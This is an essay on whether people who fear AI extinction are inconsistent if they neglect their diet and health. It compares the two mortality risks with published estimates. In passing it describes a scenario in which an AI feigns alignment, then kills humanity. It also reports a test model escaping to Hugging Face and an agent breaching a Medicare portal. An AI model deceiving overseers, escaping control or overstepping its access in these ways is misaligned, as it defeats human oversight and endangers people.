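# Worrying about AI extinction while neglecting diet and health: what the inconsistency charge shows

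## What is the charge, and who makes it?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence warn that it could end humanity. Critics often charge them with inconsistency because they neglect their own diet and health, overlook the harm that AI is doing now, or carry on as though they did not believe the warning. The charge appears in sources ranging from remarks about one man's weight to an editorial in the journal *Nature*, and the people who make it do not all want to prove the same thing.

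*Genuine question* (2023) is a plain example of the charge. A newcomer posted it in March on LessWrong, a web forum whose members discuss how to reason well and, very often, whether AI will kill everyone. The newcomer had enjoyed the writings of a leading advocate of rationality and was trying to interest friends in them. But when the friends saw a picture of the man, they could not understand why someone supposedly so rational, who wanted to live as long as possible, was overweight. The newcomer joked that the man's work might be too important to leave him time for his health, but could not stop wondering about the question.

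The most direct answer was that he had tried a number of things and that losing weight is hard. Another member pointed out that people value different things. Rationality helps someone choose means, and a person who cares mostly about money will sensibly put less effort into staying in shape than a person who cares mostly about finding a partner. A one-line answer was that a man who expects AI to kill everyone soon does not expect to live long enough for bad health to affect him, so his weight, which the friends had counted against him, shows that he means what he says.

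Forum members received the question badly, and its score stands at −42. The member who answered it directly also voted it down, granting that it seemed earnest but saying that they disliked the habit of picking on individuals and didn't want more posts like it.

### The warning itself

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction is the narrower term, since it would also be an existential catastrophe if people survived forever as the powerless wards of machines. Critics use the same definition. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about a group of ethicists who object to calamity thinking, opens with a version of it.

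The usual argument for the risk starts from the fact that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly every intellectual task. They train such a system rather than writing its goals by hand, and training can leave it with aims that its makers neither intended nor noticed. Preventing this is called alignment. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes one such case. As the psychologist Steven Pinker summarizes it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the AI waits until alignment looks solved, delivers cures and prosperity, and then in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become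 an obstacle to its expansion.

Many specialists disagree with Pinker, who thinks most such scenarios preposterous. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties (Alexander, 2026). Over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question combined the two outcomes,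 so the figure is not an estimate of extinction alone. Of the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind today's AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company, is not worried.

None of this settles whether the warning is true, but a critic who shows that one person worried about AI extinction is inconsistent still has many others to answer.

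### Three versions

In the personal version of the charge, the critic points to the speaker's own diet, weight, exercise or other health habits, as the friends on LessWrong did. The critic reasons that heart disease is a large and familiar danger while a hostile superintelligence is a speculative one, so anyone who worries about the second and neglects the first has their priorities backwards. Such criticism also extends to how worriers live in general. In September 2026 Alexander accused Pinker of having made or boosted the claim that people who fear AI deserve no trust because they lead "unconventional lifestyles", among other slights. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called the accusation puzzling and answered that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person.

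In the priorities version, the critic says that present harms to other people, from AI or from disease, deserve the attention instead. A philosopher, an AI developer and a computer scientist replied to the extinction statement on the day it came out. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent". They argued that existing systems were already doing harm, and would deepen inequality and help governments and companies undermine freedom. They said people could act on those problems at once, without waiting for a scientific advance that nobody can predict. They also saw little reason for confidence that a society that will not do the hard work on its present risks would manage later ones.

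In the sincerity version, the critic says that the speaker does not act like someone who believes the warning. Lazar and colleagues state it clearly in the same essay. They argue that if the signatories think existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, then the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres immediately and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. Lazar and colleagues suppose that most signatories think runaway AI is still some way off, and conclude that it is less urgent than the statement implies. They use the sincerity version as a step in an argument about priorities, not to accuse the signatories of lying.

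Salon (2024) published a harsher version of the charge, complaining that no group has done more to speed up the race to build human-level AI than the people who call it a race to extinction, since some helped found the leading companies, some funded them, and many went to work there. People who believe in the risk can make the charge too. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does so in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, which he posted on LessWrong under the name So8res (2026). He argues that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, does not behave sensibly given what its own leaders believe. They admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and their excuse for building it is that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their rivals. Soares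 is unsure whether that excuse is good enough, but he is sure that anyone who relies on it takes on a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances, and he thinks Anthropic is not doing so. People also use conduct to support the other side, as when they cite AI researchers who do not save for retirement.

### Three conclusions

The critic may want the audience to conclude that the risk is not real, that the speaker is insincere, or that the speaker's priorities are wrong. Each of these can be true without the others. The speaker may be sincere but mistaken about the risk, may repeat a true warning without believing it, or may be honest and right about the danger but still spend time or money in the wrong place. Soares accuses Anthropic's leaders of failing to live up to what they profess because he takes the danger to be real, so it would make no sense to cite him in support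 of the view that it is not.

The friends on LessWrong raised a slightly different doubt, about whether the man reasons well. Someone might conclude from this that the risk is not real, but only by assuming that a man who cannot manage his own life should not be trusted about machines. That reasoning has some force for a listener who has only his word to go on, but much less for one who can look at the argument or at the other people who make it.

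### From *Nature* to autumn 2026

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the priorities version of the charge in a 2021 article, before the extinction statement. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial summed it up in the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and unconstructive, and asked for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. They also wanted the coming British summit on AI to include researchers who study the technology's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. Whether that request is reasonable doesn't depend on anyone's habits.

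The editorial irritated people who were not campaigners. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the well-known economics blog Marginal Revolution, complained that the editors had dismissed the worry without engaging with it. Price and Connelly (2023), a former academic director and the current director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had a stake in the matter. Their longer reply, *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Their weightier objection was about the burden of proof. They argued that in any hazardous business, the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. In 1986, managers overruled engineers who warned that cold would cripple the space shuttle *Challenger*'s seals, and the shuttle exploded. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident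 in ten million flights, and Price and Connelly offered that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. *Nature*'s editors could not have known that the danger from AI was that small.

This is a good answer to anyone who says the risk is not real, but a weaker answer to the headline. Someone can accept that the danger is far above one in ten million and still think a regulator should spend the next hour on something else. A quip about walking and chewing gum also doesn't settle the empirical question of whether people can worry about two things at once when newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time.

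The quarrel resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the fears he described were no "marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10% and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

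Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, and senators from both ends of American politics took up the warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for a very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024, and roughly one million in the first 48 hours for another from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so the audience was ready, and a claim that keeps appearing starts to look plausible whether or not the evidence for it has changed. The size of the audience is therefore not evidence for or against Coxon's claim, since a true warning can spread in the same way as a false one.

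### The replies to Coxon

Within about two weeks several writers had answered that apocalyptic talk hides real harms. They share that sentence and not a great deal else.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon was truly worried and that Hubinger spoke in good faith. He wants legislators to deal with fraud, sexual images of children, breach of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert elections. Drawing on the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, he suggests that existential claims may be a convenient smokescreen for these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. This is the priorities version of the charge, but much of the article is about other things. Ball objects that nobody asked Hubinger where the 10% came from, and he objects to the way people describe accidents. When an OpenAI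 model got out of a test that summer and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, reporters wrote that it had "gone rogue". Ball prefers the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account, in which the usual safeguards were off, engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet, and OpenAI's security was poor. On that account, OpenAI is to blame, and calling the model rogue excuses the company.

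About three weeks later, Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he objects to the framing of the debate rather than the probabilities. He argues that the industry has set the terms by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations the rest of us cannot understand. Interviewers, he says, then defer to those men when they announce that the creations may be fatal.

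The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied two days after Coxon's announcement. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) begins by rebuking the people who were trying to destroy Coxon's reputation, and he values Coxon's testimony about what staff at the two companies think. He first objects to the prediction itself. Even if machines became superintelligent and hostile, he says, nobody has shown convincingly how they would kill every human, and knowing how to build AI does not mean knowing how wars work. He also objects that a decade of such talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that a product could kill everyone and put in billions more. This causal claim could be true even if every worrier ate well and exercised daily. Elsewhere he was milder about Coxon. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers,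 With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account exaggerated as to timing but "disconcerting (and plausible)" as a view from inside the laboratories.

Josh Marshall, who wrote that post, shares Ball's complaint that insiders cite percentages with no framework for arriving at them. The complaint is fair, but if nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify a figure low enough to ignore either, which was the point of the aviation comparison.

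Branko Marcetic comes closest to the pure priorities version. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, he calls the debate about extinction beside the point, though he allows that people should look into rogue AI and worry about superintelligence. He argues that AI does damage now because it is error-ridden and institutions are forcing it into everything. In his main example, reported by CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely said it included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces mobilised to board the ship and planes were in the air before officials saw that the report was nonsense. He also cites the use of AI to choose targets, by the American military in Iran and by Israel in Gaza, and students who let machines think for them.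 The ship example makes it hard to draw a sharp line between present harms and existential ones, because Marcetic himself says that a war between the United States and China would have a high chance of going nuclear and could threaten the survival of the species.

*Jacobin* had already published a more hostile piece, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which treats the warnings as advertising. It argues that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Seymour thus adds an attack on motives, which Ball and Marcus largely decline to make, to the complaint about distraction. The complaint also comes from outside the left. In *Quillette*, which has little else in common with *Jacobin*, Korman's *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent's breach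 of a Medicare portal. Korman argues that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse.

### Why people reach for it

Most of these writers have reasons that do not depend on anyone's inconsistency. Marcus's doubt about the route to extinction would stand if Coxon had never posted, and Ball's doubt about lax security would stand even if every AI researcher gave generously to malaria charities. But arguments like theirs take work to assess. A reader needs some idea of how companies train AI systems and why alignment might fail to judge Hubinger's 10%, while the friends on LessWrong needed only a photograph to ask why a man who fears death is overweight. Ball says that public debate has few ways to criticise what scientists and technologists claim, and people who cannot assess a claim tend to assess the person making it. Psychologists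 have run experiments on why accusations of hypocrisy are so persuasive.

The charge also applies to almost everyone, including the people who make it. Nearly every adult eats badly, drives when tired, puts off a check-up or ignores some disease that is killing strangers, so people who warn of one danger are almost always neglecting another.

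## How does one person's risk from AI compare with the risk from a poor diet?

A critic who tells someone worried about AI to look after their heart first is assuming that a poor diet is the bigger danger to that person. Expressing both risks in the same units gives a rough test of this assumption. The result depends on the person's age, which estimate of AI risk they accept, and which estimate of the harm from food they accept. Estimates of the harm from food differ more than the confident tone of health advice suggests.

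### Deaths attributed to diet

Most figures for the harm done by food come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates what kills and disables people in every country. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington publishes it. IHME's overview, *Diet*, links poor diet to 10.6% of all deaths in 2021 and 30% of deaths from cardiovascular disease. Nutrition Insight's *Study links key dietary risks and nutrient gaps* reports that researchers using the newest edition, which runs to 2023, estimated 5.91 million diet-related cardiovascular deaths in that year. They blamed mainly too much salt, too little fruit and too few whole grains.

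These numbers are calculated, because doctors do not record diet as a cause of death on death certificates. Knudsen, Baravelli and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *The burden of dietary risk factors in the Nordic and Baltic countries*. Researchers estimate how much people eat of 15 foods and nutrients, and use trials and long-running observational studies to estimate how the risk of each disease changes with intake. They then set an ideal intake for each food or nutrient, such as 340 to 350 grams a day for fruit and zero for processed meat, and calculate what fraction of deaths from each disease would be avoided if everyone ate the ideal amount.

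That fraction is (R − 1)/R, where R is the population's average risk of a disease divided by the risk at the ideal intake. Suppose half the population eats the ideal amount of fruit, and the other half eats so little that its risk of fatal heart disease is 20% higher. Then R is 1.1, and the researchers attribute 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of deaths from heart disease to a lack of fruit.

The ideal diet is demanding enough that average intake in the Nordic and Baltic countries fell short for fruit, vegetables, whole grains, legumes, nuts and fibre, Knudsen and colleagues found. The deaths attributed to diet therefore include those of many people with ordinary diets. The share of all deaths attributed to diet ranged from 8.9% in Norway and Denmark to 19.8% in Lithuania. The death count also doesn't show whether a better diet would have delayed a death by two years or thirty. Our World in Data's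 *Explore updated data on health, disease, and mortality around the world* notes that deaths attributed to the various risk factors can add up to more than the total number of deaths, because the categories overlap.

The estimates also vary considerably between editions. IHME used to associate 22% of adult deaths in 2017 with poor diet, about twice the share it now gives for 2021. The older figure excludes children, but that explains only a little of the gap. Zavalis, Pezzullo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Instability of Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Deaths and Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, compared eight editions. Deaths attributed to diet fell from 11.3 million in the 2013 edition to 7.9 million in the 2019 edition, and those attributed to red meat ranged from 25,000 to 896,000. They found large differences even between estimates for the same past year, which changes in diet can't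 explain, and they think changes in method are the likely reason.

Zavalis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the study's estimates are consistent, and that recent editions report wider margins of error. For example, *Global regional and national burden of ischemic heart disease* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in April, attributes 4.06 million deaths from heart disease in 2023 to diet, with a very wide uncertainty interval of 0.74 million to 6.22 million.

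### Years gained by eating better

In a 2022 paper in *PLOS Medicine*, Lars Fadnes and colleagues at the University of Bergen used this kind of evidence to estimate how many years of life a better diet would add. In their model, a 20-year-old American man who switched from a typical Western diet to the best one, with far more legumes, whole grains and nuts and much less red and processed meat, would gain 13.0 years if he kept it up. A woman of the same age would gain 10.7. Starting at 60 would add 8.8 years for men and 8.0 for women, and starting at 80 would add about 3.4. A compromise diet, roughly halfway to the best one, would add 7.3 years for the 20-year-old man.

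An adult's chance of dying in a given year doubles with every eight or nine years of age, so a diet that adds thirteen years of life has to cut that chance by about 65% at every age. If perfect diets prevented IHME's 10.6% of deaths at every adult age, people would have the death rates of someone about 1.4 years younger, and would live about that much longer. The Bergen model compares a typical Western diet with the best one, while IHME averages over everyone in the world, which explains part of the ninefold gap but can hardly explain all of it.

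Confounding is the usual concern. People who eat a lot of nuts and whole grains also tend to smoke less, exercise more and have more money, so in an observational study, benefits that come from these other differences can appear to come from the food. This is a particular problem for models that add up the benefits of many foods. Nutrition Insight reports that the researchers who produced the 5.91 million figure acknowledge that much of their evidence is observational, and that the difficulty of separating the effects of different foods can make individual risks look larger than they are.

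Some of the evidence on diet is experimental rather than observational. *Modifiable Lifestyle Factors in Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, a review from September 2026, finds that randomised trials support the Mediterranean diet and DASH, a diet designed to lower blood pressure. Many long-term estimates for other diets still lack that support. It is reasonable to be confident that a poor diet shortens lives but quite unsure whether the average loss is nearer one year or ten.

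### How likely is extinction from AI?

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and got different answers depending on the wording. They asked some respondents how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others about the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. Neither question set a deadline. A narrower event cannot be more probable than the wider one that contains it, so neither figure is reliable to the nearest percentage point.

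One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament covered only the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Both the tournament and the survey took place before AI gained most of its current abilities.

Individuals' estimates cover a similar range, though they don't all concern the same event. The philosopher Will MacAskill has put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 3%. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton puts the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within ten years above 10%. A comparison with heart disease requires this kind of estimate, a probability of death by a given date.

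Existential risk from AI is the wrong measure of one person's risk of death. It includes a permanent loss of control over the future, which people might survive, so the risk of death could be lower. But the risk of death could also be higher, because a disaster that killed half of humanity would give each person an even chance of dying without causing extinction.

### A 23-year-old in Britain

In July 2022 a young man in Britain, writing as AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), compared the two kinds of figure for himself in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. He was annoyed that people presented AI safety as a cause for those who care about distant future generations, and he wanted to show that the danger was to him, his family and most people now alive.

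He combined three sources. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, had published, for each year, the probability that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if that happened. British actuarial tables gave the chance of dying at each age from any ordinary cause. Over 30 years, he calculated a 3.7% chance of dying from AI and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else. (The first figure implies about a 47% chance of AGI by 2052, which is 3.7 divided by 7.9.) If he died within those 30 years, the chance that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7/(3.7 + 5.3), or 41%. No single ordinary cause accounts for more than about a quarter of deaths, so by his estimate AI was the most likely cause if he died young.

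He listed biases in both directions. Hardly anyone had done such calculations except people already inclined to worry, which probably pushed the AI figure up. But his own guess for the chance of catastrophe given AGI was 25%, well above the figure he used, and Carlsmith had more than doubled his estimate since sharing the report.

A LessWrong member called nostalgebraist found a mistake in the spreadsheet. AI can only kill someone who hasn't already died of something else. The spreadsheet allowed for earlier deaths in the column for ordinary causes but not in the one for AI, so its AI figure included some futures in which the man had already died. Correcting this lowered the ratio only slightly, because few men of that age die of ordinary causes.

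The assumption that other global disasters were negligible mattered more. A reader of the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum assumed a 0.39% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that a British person would die in it. That gives a nearly 6% risk of death over 30 years, slightly more than the risk from all ordinary causes combined. Including this risk would cut AI's share of early deaths from 41% to about 25%. The author accepted the point, with a caveat.

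Nostalgebraist's bigger complaint was about the phrase "die young". Few 23-year-olds die within 30 years, and those who do naturally die of the things that kill the young. The same reasoning would make buses a more important danger than Alzheimer's disease. The 41% would be the right number for someone who valued every year until 2052 equally and placed no value on life after that, which hardly anyone does. The author's own caveats show how much the comparison depends on the cut-off. As the period lengthens, the chance of an ordinary death approaches 100%, while the chance of death from AI cannot exceed 7.9%.

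AISafetyIsNotLongtermist replied that dying young is worse. A man who escapes Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, but a man who avoids being hit by a bus at 23 probably has 60 good years left. Both are right, and counting years of life lost instead of deaths accounts for both points.

### Redoing the sum

Repeating the original calculation with other AI estimates keeps the roughly 5% chance that a British man of 23 will die from ordinary causes within 30 years. The low estimate of AI risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, the middle one is the survey's 5%, and the high one is Hubinger's 10%. If we assume for simplicity that all of each risk falls within the 30 years, AI accounts for about 7%, 50% or 67% of his risk of dying early.

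The 5% covers every ordinary cause, and diet is a small part of it. *Global burden of ischemic heart disease attributable to dietary risks* gives a worldwide rate of 9.48 deaths per 100,000 young adults in 2021, or about 95 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) a year for each person. The 3.7% estimate for AI works out at about 1,200 micromorts a year, and Hubinger's at 10,000. The superforecasters' figure comes to about 130 a year if the risk all falls within 30 years, or around 50 if it is spread evenly to 2100. Bad diets do other harm too, but at this age it would be hard to argue that diet is the larger danger except on the lowest AI estimates. The uncertainty interval for the heart disease rate extends slightly below zero, so the data don't rule out that ordinary diets do young hearts no harm.

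Micromorts count a death at 30 the same as a death at 85. This overstates the case for worrying about diet when risk is measured over a whole lifetime, and the case for worrying about AI when it is measured over a short period. Counting years of life lost avoids this problem. An AI catastrophe would kill people of every age, whereas a poor diet mostly takes years off the end of life.

If a catastrophe is equally likely in each of the next 30 years, it would on average come when our 23-year-old is 38. In British life tables, a man of that age has about 42 years left, so a 5% chance of catastrophe shortens his life expectancy by 5% of 42 years, or 2.1 years. Hubinger's estimate is a 10% chance within a decade, when the 23-year-old would have about 52 years left, so it reduces his life expectancy by 5.2 years. For diet, we convert a share of deaths into years of life lost using the rule that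 death rates double with every eight or nine years of age. The table lists the results in order of size.

| Estimate | Expected loss for a man in his early twenties |
|---|---|
| AI: 0.38% over 30 years (superforecasters) | 2 months |
| Diet: 2.2% of deaths (low end of the range for Denmark, Knudsen and colleagues) | 3 months |
| Diet: 10.6% of deaths (IHME, 2021) | 1.4 years |
| AI: 5% over 30 years (survey median) | 2.1 years |
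| Diet: 22% of adult deaths (IHME, 2017) | 3 years |
| AI: 10% over 10 years (Hubinger) | 5.2 years |
| Diet: full change of diet at 20 (Fadnes and colleagues, American men) | 13 years |

Which risk is larger depends on the estimates used. With IHME's current figure for diet, the break-even point is an AI risk of about 3.3% over 30 years. A 23-year-old who thinks the risk is higher than that should expect to lose more life to AI than to an average diet. With the Bergen model, the break-even point rises to about 31%, so only someone very pessimistic about AI would rank diet second. All the diet figures except the last describe an average eater, and a man who eats much worse than average has more to lose from his diet.

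Age matters as much as any of these factors. A man of 60 has fewer years to lose, and quite a good chance of dying before a catastrophe happens. A 5% AI risk over 30 years shortens his life expectancy by about half a year, while a poor diet still shortens it by about a year on IHME's figure. On Hubinger's estimate, AI would shorten it by nearly two years, more than diet does. So a critic with a middling view of AI risk might be right that diet is the bigger risk for him, but wrong about a younger man.

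These calculations assume that lifespans stay as they are. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, pointed out that people who survive the arrival of AGI might then live for as long as they like, so a catastrophe would take away far more than 42 years. If that is right, AI has by far the largest expected loss in the table at almost any probability of catastrophe. But this argument multiplies a speculative probability by a speculative lifespan, and nobody should expect someone who doubts the first to accept the second.

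The size of a danger also does not settle what to do about it, because a person can easily change their diet but can do very little about superintelligence. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist said that his own figures probably did not justify working on AI for selfish reasons.

### Counted deaths and guessed probabilities

Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought he should not have made the comparison. One objected that putting the figures on one chart made them look directly comparable, even though the mortality figures came from counting people who had recently died and the AI figures were predictions of something that had never happened.

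The author disagreed. He said life tables are a shaky guide to the next 30 years because they assume that medicine will not improve and that there will be no great war or worse pandemic. They are more reliable than the AI estimates, but only by degree. Having low confidence in an estimate is no reason to think it is too high or too low, because anyone who knew which way it was wrong would already have changed it. He also thought that governments have to be able to compare nuclear war with everyday dangers, even though any estimate of its likelihood will be speculative.

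Another reader asked for error bars. If the AI figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, AI's share of early deaths might be anywhere from about 6% to 87%, which is too wide a range to support the post's title. The author asked what an error bar on a probability would mean, since his estimate already included his uncertainty. His best guess was that it might describe what he would think after much longer reflection.

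The reader is right that the title sounds far more certain than the inputs allow, but the author has the stronger argument when it comes to making a decision. Suppose a man thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.37%, 3.7% or 37%. His chance of dying is the average of the three, nearly 14%, so his uncertainty makes the danger larger than the middle figure suggests. Doubt about the number justifies looking into it further, but not treating it as zero.

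The objection also applies less well to diet than to death in general. Registrars count heart attacks, but researchers use a model to estimate the share due to food, and the top of the range in the *Nature Medicine* analysis is eight times the bottom. The evidence on diet is still much firmer than the evidence on AI. People die of heart disease every day, and randomised trials support some changes of diet, while every estimate of extinction from AI rests on argument about an event nobody has seen.

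## Should someone who expects a catastrophe still look after their health?

Someone who thinks AI is more likely to kill him than his diet may still have more reason to change his diet. Consistency depends on how much extra time or money would reduce each risk, and people often have a lot of control over a small danger and almost none over a large one. Nobody calls an 80-year-old inconsistent for fastening her seat belt, though a heart attack is far more likely to kill her than a crash.

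In symbols, the rule is to act against a danger when

Δp × V > c

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of the bad outcome that the action causes, V is the value of what would be lost, and c is the cost of acting, counting time and pleasure as well as money. In words, people should act when the reduction they can cause, multiplied by what is at stake, is greater than the cost. The total probability of the outcome does not appear in the formula.

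Economists use the same rule for spending on health. For a person with several possible causes of death, Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, derives the condition θτᵢ = pᵢ. Here τᵢ is the extra life expectancy from one more unit of care against cause i, pᵢ is the price of that unit, and θ is what the person would pay for an extra year of life. The person keeps buying protection against each cause until the last unit is only just worth its price. The size of a danger matters indirectly, because cutting the death rate from a cause by a given percentage adds more life when that rate is higher. The larger danger would deserve the effort if it were as easy to reduce, but people can't cut their risk from AI by a tenth as easily as they can their risk of heart disease.

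Δp and c vary between people. The man whose photograph puzzled the friends on LessWrong had reportedly tried several things to lose weight. If such attempts usually fail for him, another one has a small Δp and a high c, and he may be right not to try again, however dangerous his weight is.

### How pessimism changes the value of a diet

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a change of diet would give someone five more years of life on average, all of them in old age. If there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe kills him first, the expected gain falls to four years, and at 90% it falls to half a year.

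Whether he should still change his diet depends on how much he dislikes the new one. If giving up his favourite foods is as bad for him as losing one year of life, the diet is worth it unless the chance of catastrophe is above 80%. If it is as bad as losing three years, the threshold falls to 40%. At a 20% chance, therefore, only people for whom the diet was already barely worthwhile have reason to skip it, whereas at 90% nearly everyone has reason to skip all but the easiest changes. The estimates of AI risk discussed earlier, from 0.38% to Hubinger's 10% within a decade, would reduce the diet's five-year gain by at most half a year if no further risk followed.

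Expecting a catastrophe is a better excuse for neglecting your health when you are young than when you are old. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% in every decade, and the five extra years of life start at 80. A 20-year-old has a 53% chance of reaching 80 without a catastrophe, so the extra years are worth about 2.7 years to him. A 60-year-old has an 81% chance, so they are worth about four.

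Some benefits of a good diet come early, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes, and a catastrophe in 2045 would not reduce them. In *The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis*, the psychologists Brown and Pepper (2024) mention research in which people who ate more fruit and vegetables had visibly more attractive skin within six weeks. They suggest that health campaigns should stress these quick benefits to people who wrongly believe they won't live long enough for the slow ones.

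### What one person's work on AI is worth

In a second example, also with an invented number, someone's work cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. About eight billion people are alive, so the work saves about eight lives on average across all the possible outcomes. It lowers the worker's own risk of death by a thousandth of a micromort. If he has 50 years left, that adds about a second and a half to his life expectancy.

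A selfish person would do much better to improve his diet, for example by eating more beans, than to work on AI safety. Even if that work were a thousand times more effective, it would lower his own risk of death by only one micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of dying), while diet-related heart disease exposes the average young adult to roughly 95 micromorts a year.

Concern for other people reverses the result. If the eight people would each have had 40 more years, the work saves 320 years of life, compared with five from the diet. If the two take the same effort, he should prefer the work as long as he values a year of a stranger's life more than about 1/64 as much as a year of his own. Most people who give to charity or vote for foreign aid probably meet that standard, at least some of the time.

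The selfish conclusion is much more secure than the altruistic one, because nobody knows how much a given person's work cuts the risk. The reduction could be one in a billion, far more, or nothing, and the work may even increase the risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, warns that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on making AI more capable, which he thinks makes things worse. If he is right, Δp is negative for them. It is also unclear whether someone with altruistic aims should work on AI or on some other problem.

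People can both look after their diet and work on AI, so the comparison in the two illustrations matters only where diet and AI work compete for the same time, money or willpower.

### Dying only once

Economists call AI and heart disease competing risks, meaning that escaping one benefits a person only if no other cause of death kills them first. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, used the idea to criticise officials for usually counting only the deaths that a health programme prevents from the disease it targets. If a vaccine makes a child more likely to survive one disease, parents have more reason to protect the child from others, so the programme may do more good than officials count.

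In the simplest case, a man knows that a catastrophe will kill him at 50 and that his heart would otherwise fail at 80, so spending money on his heart would not extend his life. An earlier version of the paper, *Applying the competing-risks model to multi-cause mortality*, argues that because nobody can die twice, people will spend resources only on the most immediate cause of death until another becomes equally pressing. They will therefore end up roughly equalising their risks.

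Dow and colleagues looked for evidence in tetanus vaccination during pregnancy, which protects newborns from tetanus but does nothing directly for their weight. *The Production of Child Health in Kenya* (Mwabu 2008) reports that in survey data from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, vaccinated mothers had heavier babies. Dow and colleagues' explanation was that a mother whose baby is safer from tetanus has more reason to invest in the rest of her prenatal care. Mwabu found a similar association in Kenya, using a 1994 survey that recorded birth weights for 4,038 children.

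A referee objected that the model was inconsistent because it assumed the vaccine had no direct effect on weight, yet the estimated effect was positive. Mwabu answered that the estimate reflected the extra care and should fall to zero once researchers included all of that care in the analysis, but he lacked the data to check. His answer is coherent, but there could also be a simpler explanation: mothers who go to clinics for a vaccine may already be more careful or live nearer to good care.

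Chang accepts the reasoning when people know when each danger will strike, but shows that it fails when they don't. If each cause of death has a constant yearly rate, life expectancy is one divided by the sum of the rates, so lowering any rate increases life expectancy somewhat, even if another is much higher. So there is no general reason to equalise risks or to ignore all but the nearest.

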